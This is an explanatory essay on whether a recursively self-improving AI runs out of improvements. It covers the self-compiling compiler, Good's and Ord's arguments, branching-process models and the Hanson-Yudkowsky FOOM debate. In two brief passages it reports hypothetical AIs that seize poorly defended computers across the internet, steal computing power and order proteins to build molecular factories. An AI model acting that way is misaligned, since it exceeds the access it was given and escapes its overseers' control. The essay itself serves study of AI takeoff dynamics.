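# When a self-improving AI runs out of ideas for improving itself

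## The question: what happens after the first round of improvements

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed it since the 1960s, mostly as a route to machines far more capable than people. AI companies now discuss it as a practical matter. The programmer Willison (2026) defines RSI as AI systems helping to train their successors, and notes that OpenAI has published on the subject without spelling out the abbreviation. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had yet achieved such systems but that "they could arrive before most institutions are prepared."

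In the simplest form of the loop, a system lists the improvements to itself that it can think of, makes them, becomes more capable, and looks for more. The last step is uncertain. The improved system may see possibilities that its predecessor could not, or it may look over its own design and find that it has already done everything it knows how to do.

### A compiler that compiles itself

An optimizing compiler is an everyday example of the disappointing outcome. It translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run, and rewrites the code along the way so that the result runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can process its own code to produce a faster compiler. But an optimizer may change only a program's speed, not its results, so the faster compiler makes exactly the same optimizations as the slower one. Running it on its own code again produces the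 same compiler as before in less time.

The example of a compiler that optimizes itself appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects a 2008 exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's version, the compiler rewrites itself once, gets a speed boost he loosely puts at 50%, and never improves again. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes gains that shrink with each round, from perhaps 20% on the first application to 3% on the second and nothing after a few more. These numbers are illustrative and too loose to rely on.

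A compiler might still gain speed more than once if it works under a time limit. It may stop before it has tried every optimization it knows, and a faster version gets further in the same time. Yudkowsky also works through this case. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and each gain leads to another one-fifth its size. The compiler ends up 20% faster than the original, then 24%, then 24.8%, and it never gets past 25%. The original compiler could have found all of the later optimizations itself, given enough time.

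Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares the compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond and spends the $500 in interest it pays each year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. For compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the interest. The comparison is good but incomplete, because an investor can always find another bond to buy. A self-improving system has to discover its next improvement itself, and the main question is whether it can.

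### Terms

A *candidate improvement* is a specific change a system can think of that might make it or its successor more capable. *The list* is all the candidate improvements that a system at a given level of capability can think of but has not yet tried. A *capability jump* is the gain in ability a system gets from putting a batch of them in place. *Renewal* is the appearance, after a capability jump, of candidate improvements that the earlier system could not have found. In a *stall*, the loop still runs but yields no further gain, or gains too slow to matter. The self-compiled compiler makes a capability jump, gets no renewal, and stalls.

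The words "too slow to matter" are there because a system can stall while it still has many ideas for improving itself. In another chapter of the debate, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is still improving itself, but so slowly that it would need fifty more years to make just the changes it already has in mind. He counts this AI as flatlined, which is right for most purposes.

A stall may also be temporary. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a mailing-list message to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) described a pattern in which a fundamental breakthrough brings a series of big wins, slow optimization follows, and eventually another big win "opens up a new vista." The later essay on recursion has a similar thought experiment about engineers who run as software on the chips they design. Chips stop improving for ten years of the engineers' own working time, until a hard-won breakthrough restarts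 progress.

Some definitions of recursive self-improvement rule out stalling from the start. Yampolskiy reserves the term for a system that gets better at getting better, and adds that such a system is theorized to escape diminishing returns. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, describes a process in which each step yields exponentially more improvements than the one before. Under these definitions, a loop that runs out of ideas was never recursive self-improvement, so we can't ask how often recursive self-improvement stalls. The philosopher Toby Ord's much broader usage, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lets us ask that question because it leaves the outcome open. He includes loops in which people do nearly all the work, as well as loops in which an AI edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch. The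 gains from these loops may explode, merely speed progress up by some multiple, or fizzle out.

Yampolskiy's stricter test still rules out a system that only acquires more memory of the kind it already uses, because that system will perform better without becoming any better at improving itself. To pass, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

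The best-known argument that the self-improvement loop would keep going comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

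By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who built it, so it is reasonable to expect that it could improve on their work at least once. An explosion also requires the machine's successor to design something better still, and each later successor to do the same. Ord notes that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text. Good gives no argument that each increase in ability is enough to find the next one.

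The philosopher David Chalmers later tried to make the reasoning explicit. As Yampolskiy reports it, Chalmers argues by mathematical induction that if an AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, and that one can do likewise, then after enough generations the result is superintelligent. The proof assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation of AIs. This fills the gap by assuming something very close to renewal. The compiler is a small case in which performance rises but design ability does not. A defender of Good could fairly reply that a compiler has no understanding of compilers, whereas a machine better than every human engineer would understand its own design very well. That is a good reason not to give the compiler much weight, but it does not show that understanding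 grows fast enough to make each further step possible.

Good's contemporary John von Neumann allowed for both outcomes. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he proposed that there is a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. Below that level the process degenerates, and above it the process can become explosive, with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself. According to Yampolskiy, the fundamental open problem of the field is whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one.

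### Why a loop stops

Every stall looks like a flat line on a graph of capability against time. Four quite different conditions can cause one, and discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish them.

The system may think of nothing new, as happens with the compiler. The compiler has already used every optimization it knows, and running faster doesn't help it find others.

A system may also produce thousands of new ideas and be no better off because none of them works when tried. The extreme case is a brute-force method, described by Yampolskiy, that goes through every possible string of source code up to some length and selects one that it can prove to be an improvement. This search almost never runs out of candidates, and it will find a better program within its limits if one exists, but it is hopelessly slow because nearly every string it examines is useless. The number of new ideas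 is therefore weak evidence of renewal, since some of them also have to be good.

A system may instead have good ideas and no means of testing them. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats this as a major obstacle, because a fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments AI researchers can run in parallel. Yudkowsky's AI with its fifty-year backlog is in a similar position. In his story, it escapes by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet, not by having a cleverer idea about intelligence, and the added computing power speeds up the work it was already doing.

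Finally, there may be no better design to find. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly cannot get better at it. Nobody knows where any such limit lies for general-purpose AI. Yampolskiy thinks an upper bound may restrict all self-improving software to a finite number of worthwhile rewrites. Yudkowsky accepts that the laws of physics set limits, but expects them to be very far above the human brain. Anyone who attributes a stall near human level to such a limit needs to explain why the limit would be there.

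Renewal has failed only if the list of ideas is empty or the ideas on it fail. If good ideas are waiting to be tested, the shortage is of something other than ideas, and at a true ceiling there are no improvements left to find. These cases need different remedies. More computing power helps clear a backlog of untested ideas, but it does very little for a compiler that has exhausted its optimizations. That compiler would start improving again if a human engineer added one new optimization, though one more good idea is of little use to a laboratory that already has more than it can try.

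### What the loop can change, and who changes it

The length of the list depends on which parts of the system can be changed. In current AI, the easiest part to change is the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. Developers or the model itself can alter it without retraining. Deeper changes alter the training method or the architecture (the layout of the neural network), and changes can also extend beyond software to the chips. A revised scaffold can be used immediately, whereas a new training method requires a training run and a new chip has to be made in a factory.

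A loop may stall at one of these levels and continue at another. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. If better software alone cannot keep progress accelerating, adding better chips might, and if that falls short, growth in chip production could make up the difference. A claim that an AI has run out of ideas is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the AI was trying to improve.

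It also matters whether the ideas come from the AI, its human developers, or both. Yampolskiy distinguishes direct self-improvement, where the AI makes every modification, from indirect forms, such as a team of human scientists and AI programs. At present, both people and AI contribute. Ord lists cases in which AI systems have already found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. In Yudkowsky's account, a newly built AI left to improve itself would stall almost immediately, so its programmers have to keep improving it until it can take over. If the AI ran out of ideas while people were still contributing their own, progress would slow toward the pace of the people but would not stop.

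People have also tried this kind of loop without AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. His group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He thinks a few more key insights would hardly have helped, because effective tools require thousands of small insights that usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thinks the tools did too little to speed up the team's engineering. Both describe a group whose excellent first improvements did not lead quickly enough to the next ones, although the loss of funding makes Engelbart's project an imperfect test.

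There are three main views about what to expect from AI. Yudkowsky holds that a jump in capability either opens up enough new improvements to cause runaway growth or too few to keep the process going, with only a narrow range of cases in between. Economists who follow Charles Jones's 1995 model of growth hold that ideas get harder to find but don't run out, so progress depends on whether research effort rises faster than the difficulty does. Others hold that ideas are plentiful and that progress is limited by the time and computing power needed to test them.

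## A simple model of when the list renews and when it runs out

The three views disagree about what happens to the list after a capability jump, and a simple model helps show how they differ. The model can start with a count of ideas, then account for how hard the next idea is to reach, and then for how much each improvement adds. The numbers in the examples are illustrations, not estimates for any real AI system.

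### Counting ideas

Suppose a system has a list of twenty improvements that would work. It completes all twenty, and some of them make new improvements possible. For example, a larger memory lets the system use a planning method that has to keep track of more. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new workable improvements that a completed improvement makes possible.

At k = 0.8, the first twenty improvements lead to sixteen more on average. Those sixteen lead to about thirteen, the thirteen to about ten, and so on. The total comes to 20/(1 − 0.8), or 100 improvements, and then the list is empty. At k = 0.95 the total is 400.

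In this model, the process can continue after a capability jump that brings no new ideas, because the system still has the other nineteen ideas to work on. The loop ends because each improvement brings, on average, fewer than one new idea, and the decline can be slow. At k = 0.95, the list still has an average of about twelve ideas after ten rounds, and that average takes 59 rounds to fall below one. Someone who watched only the early rounds could easily think the loop would keep going.

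The comparison with nuclear physics comes from Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called k. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago tested the first nuclear pile by pulling out a control rod a little at a time. Several times the radiation rose and levelled off. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky stresses the small difference between a k of 0.9994, at which the reaction dies away, and 1.0006, at which it keeps growing until someone stops it.

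He also says the comparison fails in places, because every split in the pile is the same event, whereas a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Discoveries also differ so much that they are hard to count in a common unit. He still thinks it makes sense to look at a self-improving AI as a whole and ask what its average k is. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he uses k as a metaphor and claims that human knowledge has built on itself with k above 1 while human brains stayed roughly the same.

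A loop with k below 1 can still be very useful if people keep supplying ideas. Each outside idea leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting the original, which is five at k = 0.8 and twenty at k = 0.95. Such an AI would multiply the work of human researchers several times over, but it would stop improving soon after they stopped contributing ideas.

### Running out by bad luck

When k is above 1, the list grows on average and the process can continue indefinitely. It can still end early if the first few ideas all happen to produce no new ones.

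To calculate the risk, we have to specify how the number of new ideas varies around its average. The usual simple choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent events in a fixed period. With an average of 1.05, about 35% of improvements lead to no new idea, 37% lead to one, and 28% lead to two or more.

Let q be the probability that everything descending from a single idea eventually dies out. If the idea leads to three others, all three lines have to die, which happens with probability q × q × q. If it leads to none, the line is already dead. Averaging over all the possible numbers of new ideas gives the equation q = e^(k(q − 1)). One solution is always q = 1, but when k is above 1 there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct probability. For k = 1.05 it is about 0.91, so a loop that begins with a single idea will probably fail even though k is above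 the threshold. A loop that begins with twenty ideas fails only if all twenty lines die, which has probability q²⁰, or about 0.14.

| k | Average total from 20 ideas | Probability that the list runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1.01 | no limit | 0.67 |
| 1.05 | no limit | 0.14 |
| 1.20 | no limit | 0.0005 |

When k is above 1, nearly all of the risk that the list runs out comes early. At k = 1.05, once the list has grown to a hundred ideas, the chance that it runs out is less than one in ten thousand. The loops that do run out are hard to distinguish from loops with k below 1, which are certain to run out. They complete about 410 improvements on average before they stop, almost the same as the 400 for a loop with k = 0.95.

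The Poisson distribution probably understates the risk that the list runs out. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky describes insights as pieces of knowledge, such as calculus, that make a whole range of problems easier to solve. If progress depends on rare insights, most improvements lead to very few new ideas and a few lead to a great many. Suppose nineteen improvements in twenty lead to none and the twentieth leads to 21. The average is still 1.05, but the probability that a list of twenty ideas runs out rises from 0.14 to about 0.91. Even an accurate measurement of k would therefore leave the risk of a stall very uncertain without some knowledge of how unevenly improvements produce new ideas.

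*Why AI may not foom* (2013), an essay on LessWrong, makes two objections to the chain-reaction picture. One, which is correct, is that the picture gives no time scale. At k = 1.0006, a quantity takes about 1,155 generations to double. In Fermi's pile, each generation took roughly a tenth of a second, so doubling took two minutes. If a generation of AI improvements took a week, doubling at the same k would take 22 years.

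The other objection is that minds don't work in bursts of insight that either spread or die. A person who has no immediate idea about a problem can keep thinking, and an AI could fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search. I think this is a strong reason to doubt that the list would ever be completely empty, but a weaker reason to doubt that progress would stall, because the fallback search may be far too slow to matter.

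### Gaps between ideas

Counting ideas leaves out how hard they are to reach. Suppose a system is at level 100 on some capability scale, and the ideas within its reach would raise it by 12 points in all. The next idea after those requires level 115. The system improves to 112 and stops. Hundreds of good ideas may require level 115 or higher, but none of them is on its list. If a human researcher then contributes a 3-point improvement, the system reaches 115 and starts improving itself again.

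A system that starts at 104 with the same 12 points' worth of ideas reaches 116 and passes the gap without a pause. Both systems make the same capability jump, but only the second gets renewal. Renewal depends on the size of the jump compared with the distance to the next idea. A jump of fifty points fails if the next idea is sixty points away, even though a jump of one point is enough to reach an idea half a point away.

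An outside observer can't tell how wide a gap is, because a system stuck at level 112 shows the same flat line whether the next idea requires level 115 or level 300. The value of k doesn't help predict a gap either, because each improvement may open up two more until the system reaches the gap.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky calls a search space rough if good opportunities are spread unevenly through it. A steady effort may find easy improvements for a long time and then reach a region where they are hard. The reverse can also happen, so a hard patch is only weak evidence that the good ideas have run out. He expects self-improvement to amplify even small amounts of roughness. Human engineers who reach a hard patch are as clever as they were before and can keep working at the same rate, but a self-improving system depends on its own gains to speed up its work, so when the gains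 shrink, the next ones take longer to arrive.

A long run of progress requires the system to get past many gaps. If it has a 95% chance of clearing each one, its chance of clearing twenty in a row is only about 36%, and it will certainly get stuck eventually. For the system to have a real chance of going on forever, its jumps have to grow relative to the gaps, and quickly enough that the remaining risks add up to something small. For example, if the chance of failure is 5% at the first gap and halves at each one after that, the chance that the system never gets stuck is about 90%.

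Some gaps only cause delay. *Why AI may not foom* suggests ranking improvements by how much they add for the work they require, then grouping them into tiers that each double the quality of the software. A system twice as capable works twice as fast, so if each tier takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubling time stays constant. If the work more than doubles, growth is slower than exponential. A rough patch is a tier that takes, say, ten times as much work as the last one. The system gets through it in five times the usual doubling time and may then return to its earlier pace. This picture is reasonable if the missing idea is merely hard to find, but wrong if the system lacks an ability the idea depends on, because more time wouldn't help.

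The method of search also affects which gaps the system can cross. Hill-climbing tries small changes, keeps the best, and stops when no small change helps, even if a much better design is a little further away. Brute-force search can find that design, but only if it is close enough to reach in a reasonable time. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the blogger niplav (2020) proposed running both methods on an artificial search space with many dimensions, to study how a more intelligent system might search better for its next improvement. niplav lists the page's confidence level as "highly unlikely", so the model is best treated as a way to explore the question.

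### The size of the gains

A list of ideas that never runs out can still produce very little improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out the conditions for unlimited growth, which show what an endlessly renewed list would have to produce to sustain it.

Ord begins with a general equation, dA/dt = f(A), in which the rate of improvement depends on the current capability, A. Capability can rise without limit only if f(A) is above zero at every level from the starting point upward. Ord calls this the positivity condition. It fails in the gap example, where f(A) is zero at 112, so the system never gets past that level, however fast it would improve above 115. Ord adds that the condition is stricter than necessary, since it doesn't allow capability to dip and then recover. If the rate can also depend on time, as it would if people kept contributing ideas, a system could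 decline for a while and still take off later.

A rate close to zero is almost as bad as a rate of zero. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate. If a system usually gains one point a week but only a hundredth of a point a week between 112 and 115, those three points take 300 weeks. The system satisfies the positivity condition, but for nearly six years it would look completely stalled.

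AI systems, however, improve in rounds rather than continuously, and Ord's main theorem covers this case. Each round adds some gain to capability and takes some time, which he calls the generation time. Capability goes to infinity in a finite time if and only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite total. If the generation times add up to infinity, capability is still finite at any given time, however large the gains are. It also stays finite if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time but their gains add up to a finite total.

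Only the requirement on gains affects renewal. Suppose each round adds 10% less capability than the one before. The system never stops finding improvements, but together they add only ten times as much as the first. If the first gain doubles its capability, the system can approach eleven times its starting level but never exceed it. It would improve greatly and then stall, even while it kept finding new ideas.

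Now suppose that each gain is the first gain divided by the number of the round, so that the second round gives half as much and the third gives a third. Ord uses this series as an example because its sum has no limit, but the sum grows extremely slowly. After 22 rounds the total is 3.7 times the first gain, compared with 9 times for the series that shrinks by 10% a round. Reaching ten times the first gain takes more than 12,000 rounds, or about a thousand years at one round a month. For as long as anyone is likely to watch, the series with no limit has a much smaller total. Early results are therefore a poor guide to whether a system's growth has a limit, and the limit may matter much less in practice than how far the system gets in the first few dozen rounds.

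Shorter rounds could change this. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, because the researchers now run twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If rounds shortened like this, even shrinking gains would take capability to infinity in a finite time, provided they shrank as slowly as a half, a third, a quarter and so on.

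Ord doubts that this can happen, because he thinks every feedback loop takes some minimum time. That minimum ranges from seconds for a new scaffold to decades for the successor to today's chip-making machines. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects them to run out of gains quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. He thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might improve somewhat but is very unlikely to take off. A minimum time per round wouldn't cause a stall by itself. If each round still adds a fixed amount, growth is linear, and if each round adds a fixed percentage, growth is exponential.

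Ord also lists several ceilings on capability that would stop the loop altogether, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and gaps in the available training data. He adds that progress may stop before any of these because of "limitations inherent in the starting AI." This case is the closest to an empty list, because better designs exist but the system can't reach them.

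### Why smooth equations leave out the stall

Many models of AI progress use a narrower equation, dA/dt = cA^p, where A is capability and c is a positive constant. The growth exponent p describes how the rate of improvement changes as capability rises. If p is below zero, growth keeps slowing down. Growth is linear at p = 0 and exponential at p = 1. If p is above 1, capability becomes infinite in finite time.

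Growth never stops, though, because the right-hand side is above zero for any value of p, as long as A and c are both above zero. In one of Ord's examples, p = −999, and each doubling of capability multiplies the elapsed time by roughly 2^1000, a number with more than 300 digits. This system has stalled in practice, but its capability still has no upper limit in theory. Ord points out that growth without end is only a by-product of the equation's simple form, and that slightly more flexible equations level off easily.

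For this reason, an estimate of p can't rule out a complete stall. Suppose a system improves in proportion to its capability until it reaches a gap at level 112. A researcher who measures it between levels 50 and 110 finds that p = 1 fits perfectly, and predicts that it will reach 224 after one more doubling. Instead, the system stays at 112. The measurements were correct, but they all came from below the gap, and the researcher assumed that the same curve would continue above it.

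Ord similarly points out that whether a system's growth is explosive depends on f(A) at all levels, while measurements cover only some of them. He still counts good returns over a range of capability as some evidence that an explosion is possible, and the same reasoning applies to renewal. A system that has already passed dozens of gaps of different sizes is more likely to pass the next one than a system that has passed two. But this argument relies on the system's record and needs separate support, which the value of p doesn't provide.

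Smooth equations are a good approximation when improvements are small and frequent. Ord compares AI feedback with the howl produced when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe well. Rounds of AI development can take months, and a single missing idea could hold up a whole round, so a smooth curve may describe them less well. The economists' equation for producing ideas, which appears later with the estimates of r, has the same strength and weakness.

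Even when the equation is right, growth can be too slow to matter. *Why AI may not foom* describes an AI in 2080 that matches the whole AI research community after 80 years of work. If it adds one year's worth of research each year, its software improves by about 1.3% in the first year and takes more than fifty years to double in quality. This calculation treats every year of research since 2000 as equal. It probably understates the rate, because a field usually has far more researchers at the end of such a period than at the start. Still, it shows that exponential growth can amount to a stall if the exponent is small enough.

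### What the model leaves out

In the model, each idea leads to its own successors independently of the others. In practice, some improvements only work together. A new training method may be useless without a new kind of data, and two ideas that each led to no others may lead to a third when combined. The number of possible combinations grows with the number of completed improvements, which would raise k over time. Systems also tend to take the easiest and most valuable improvements first, which would lower k.

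The model leaves out the effort of testing ideas. It counts only ideas that work and assumes the system can identify them. It also reduces capability to a single number, and the choice of number can create or hide a stall. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Its percentage of correct answers levels off at 100%, while the average time between its mistakes rises toward infinity.

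More computing power can change k without any new idea. In another chapter of the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a pile. The neutrons behave as before, but each one has more uranium to pass through and is more likely to cause another split. Likewise, if an AI's code runs on ten thousand times as much hardware, an improvement to that code has a larger effect and is likely to lead to more improvements.

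The model's largest omission is that k may depend on capability. Suppose k starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.01 each round as the remaining ideas get harder. The list grows from twenty ideas to about 143 over the first twenty rounds, then starts to shrink as k drops below 1. It is back under twenty after forty rounds and close to empty after fifty. If k instead starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.01 each round, the list shrinks to about two ideas before k reaches 1. Whether it then recovers depends on whether those two happen to lead to others or someone adds more in time.

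## The view that a jump either opens new improvements or ends the process

If k changes with capability, it matters a great deal whether k tends to rise or fall as a system improves. In his posts for a December 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI will either stop improving almost at once or improve too fast for people to react. Hanson and Yudkowsky call the fast outcome "FOOM", by which Yudkowsky means that an AI becomes far more intelligent than anything else around within weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He thinks steady progress at a pace people would find familiar is very unlikely.

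### What feedback changes

Yudkowsky says the speed of progress depends on slope, resources and efficiency. Slope is the number and quality of the opportunities where a system is currently searching. Resources are the computing power, sensory data and trials it can spend on the search. Efficiency is how well it uses them, which depends on its design and what it already knows. A compiler that has made every optimization it knows has run out of slope. A laboratory with a backlog of good ideas has plenty of slope but too few resources.

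He argues that one part of efficiency hardly changed in human history. Natural selection produced the human brain, and people used their brains to invent science, which helped them understand gravity and build bridges, but none of this gave anyone a better brain. An AI could use what it discovers to improve its own mind. Suppose someone asks it to improve on a certain algorithm for storing and recalling memories, and its own memory happens to use that algorithm. Once it finds a better method, it can install that method in itself and start the next problem with a better memory.

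In Yudkowsky's bond analogy, such an AI reinvests its interest instead of spending it. He replaces y = f(t), where progress depends only on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on how much progress there has been. If f is linear, progress becomes exponential, and if f is exponential, progress reaches infinity in a finite time. He uses these equations to warn against extending past trends, which all come from a world in which researchers' brains stayed the same. He doesn't think equations this simple can describe a real self-improving AI.

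In a comment to Hanson, Yudkowsky says that most AIs won't take off, and that a feedback loop can also "bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. His examples are the self-optimizing compiler and Eurisko, a 1980s program that rewrote some of its own rules. Both were far weaker designers than the people who built them, and at each level they had "a limited number of opportunities, which once used up are gone." This is the closest these posts come to describing an AI that uses up its list of improvements and finds no new ones, but Yudkowsky doesn't extend the remark from these two weak programs to AI in general.

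### The keyhole

Self-improvement links many steps together, so Yudkowsky expects it either to "peter out rapidly as improvements fail to yield further improvements" or to run away. Steady progress would require returns to diminish at a rate within a narrow range, which he calls a keyhole. The process would stop if returns diminished slightly faster than this and run away if they diminished slightly more slowly.

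He thinks history makes the keyhole even harder to hit. Natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains, which stayed about the same, then improved technology exponentially or faster. If technology starts improving the brains, he sees no reason to expect progress to follow either pattern. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies the same reasoning to computer chips. It would be an unlikely coincidence if chips became much harder to design just as AIs took over designing them. The difficulty might rise later, but by then the AIs would already have made the earlier gains. This is a good argument against expecting a stall at exactly the moment AI takes over the research, but it doesn't rule out a stall at any other time.

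Yudkowsky admits some loopholes in his argument. All the curves might change drastically just beyond the range people have observed, or intelligent design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not. In the chapter *Hard Takeoff* he dismisses the idea that an intelligent designer would use up the easy improvements and then slow down. He thinks people who argue this have to adjust the rate of slowing to get the gentle result they want, and he asks why the easy improvements should end near the human level. But a designer who can see which improvements are easy will make those first, so diminishing returns are less contrived than he suggests.

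He also cast doubt on the historical premise in a postscript. He said he had called the growth of human knowledge exponential out of a habit of thought borrowed from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and he was no longer sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all of history before. If knowledge grows more slowly than exponentially when brains stay equally able, using that knowledge to build better brains gives a gentler curve than the one he started with.

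He thinks the sharpest acceleration comes when an AI can do AI theory. It would have to be able to rewrite a standard AI textbook, which is much harder than editing its own code. Until then, it can only refine a design whose main principles came from people. Once it can replace those principles, many new improvements should become possible at once. He expects this ability to appear at roughly the human level, but admits that this estimate rests on little more than intuition.

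*Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, another chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky, describes two outcomes that would count against Yudkowsky's theory. In the first, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart person and then stops. In the second, researchers push an AI past that level and it goes on improving smoothly, with no explosion. He allows that researchers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, but he thinks this unlikely and says it would count somewhat against him. The second outcome is the more useful test because people and AI systems now build new AI together. However, he doesn't say how far past the level of a very smart person smooth progress could go before he would give up the theory.

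The 2013 paper describes a scenario in which an AI uses up its easy improvements. The AI rewrites its software and buys or steals more computing power. By the time such "immediately accessible improvements run out", it is clever enough to start on a completely different set. It works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, uses them to build molecular factories, and has those factories make faster processors. The scenario depends on the size of the first jump, because an AI that gained somewhat less would finish with its software and have no way to improve its hardware.

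### The evidence from brain evolution

Yudkowsky also gives the opposing case, which he calls the intelligence fizzle. For most interesting problems in computer science, a linear improvement in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work w into improving itself would then gain only log(w), and putting that gain back in would add almost nothing. If w is a million, its natural logarithm is about 13.8. Adding 13.8 to w raises the logarithm by about 0.00001.

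Chess programs partly fit this pattern. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program only linear gains in its rating, but a better program can achieve a higher rating with less computing power. According to the paper, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power. So poor returns on computing power don't imply poor returns on ideas. But human programmers supplied those ideas, and neither program could have found them.

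Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection works without insight, through the accumulation of small, helpful changes to existing genes, and he assumes that its resources and efficiency stayed about the same. If better brains had become rapidly harder to find, each step toward the human brain should have taken far longer than the one before. He sees no sign of this. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Homo habilis* took to become *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and he doubts that it takes a thousand times as many genes to build as a chimpanzee's. He concludes that the search for better brains had no diminishing returns up to at least the human level.

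Hanson asked whether any published research supported the claim, and said that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to establish it. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know whether anyone had studied the question. He knew that selection on brain genes had been stronger in the human line, but not a thousand times stronger, and he thought that was enough for his argument. Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's method. He preferred theories that hundreds of researchers had tested over decades, and he thought Yudkowsky was asking people to trust new ones that nobody had checked.

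Hanson is right about brain size. It measures how much tissue evolution used, but it is weak evidence of how long evolution searched for a good way to arrange that tissue. The timing of the species is better evidence, because time is a reasonable measure of how much evolution searched. But the comparison doesn't measure how much ability each species gained. If *Homo sapiens* gained less than *Homo erectus* did, equal times would mean diminishing returns.

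In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky raises the related problem that people may single out *Homo erectus* because it lived long enough ago to have its own species name, rather than because anyone has measured its intelligence. He calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and says his longer analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

The 2013 paper also devotes a section to a selection effect. Only a species whose ancestors got past every gap can ask whether there were any gaps. Other apes had just as long to evolve and did not reach the human level. A smooth record in the one lineage that succeeded is therefore weak evidence of how often a search gets stuck.

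The record is also very coarse. Natural selection could have been stuck at one gap for fifty thousand years without leaving any obvious trace in a comparison between species. An AI might cross the same gap in a day, or might never cross it if it searches differently. The evidence does support the claim that a path of small improvements led from ape brains to human ones, so a lack of better designs is a poor explanation for a stall far below the human level. We can infer much less from it about what lies above that level, or about neural networks with a very different design.

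### Hockey sticks

In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, Hanson compares Yudkowsky's argument to the business plans of the dot-com boom, whose sales forecasts stayed low for a while and then shot upward. He imagines a company that studies many possible models of demand for its product. In almost all of them, demand grows either much more slowly or much faster than the interest rate. Investors lose most of a million dollars in the slow models and make billions in the fast ones. The company concludes that it is an excellent investment even if a fast model has only a 0.1% chance of being correct.

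Hanson objects that very few million-dollar investments have made billions, no matter how many models predict it. Nations and species also have complicated dynamics, yet few grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long. He also doesn't think feedback makes AI special. For example, cheaper transport lets people trade over larger areas, which supports more specialised industries, including ones that improve transport. In an earlier post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he describes "storms" in which a group of tools help improve one another. These usually run out quickly, and he counts no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

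Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs won't take off, and said a good AI design seems even harder to create than Microsoft's business plan. But he argued that no universal law of diminishing returns prevents that kind of growth, since Microsoft and Google exist. He blamed many of the diminishing returns in human economies on poor incentives, the difficulty of running large organisations, regulation and taxes, and said these would not plausibly affect a single mind. He asked what argument there was for more fundamental diminishing returns, and Hanson answered that people take the easiest gains first.

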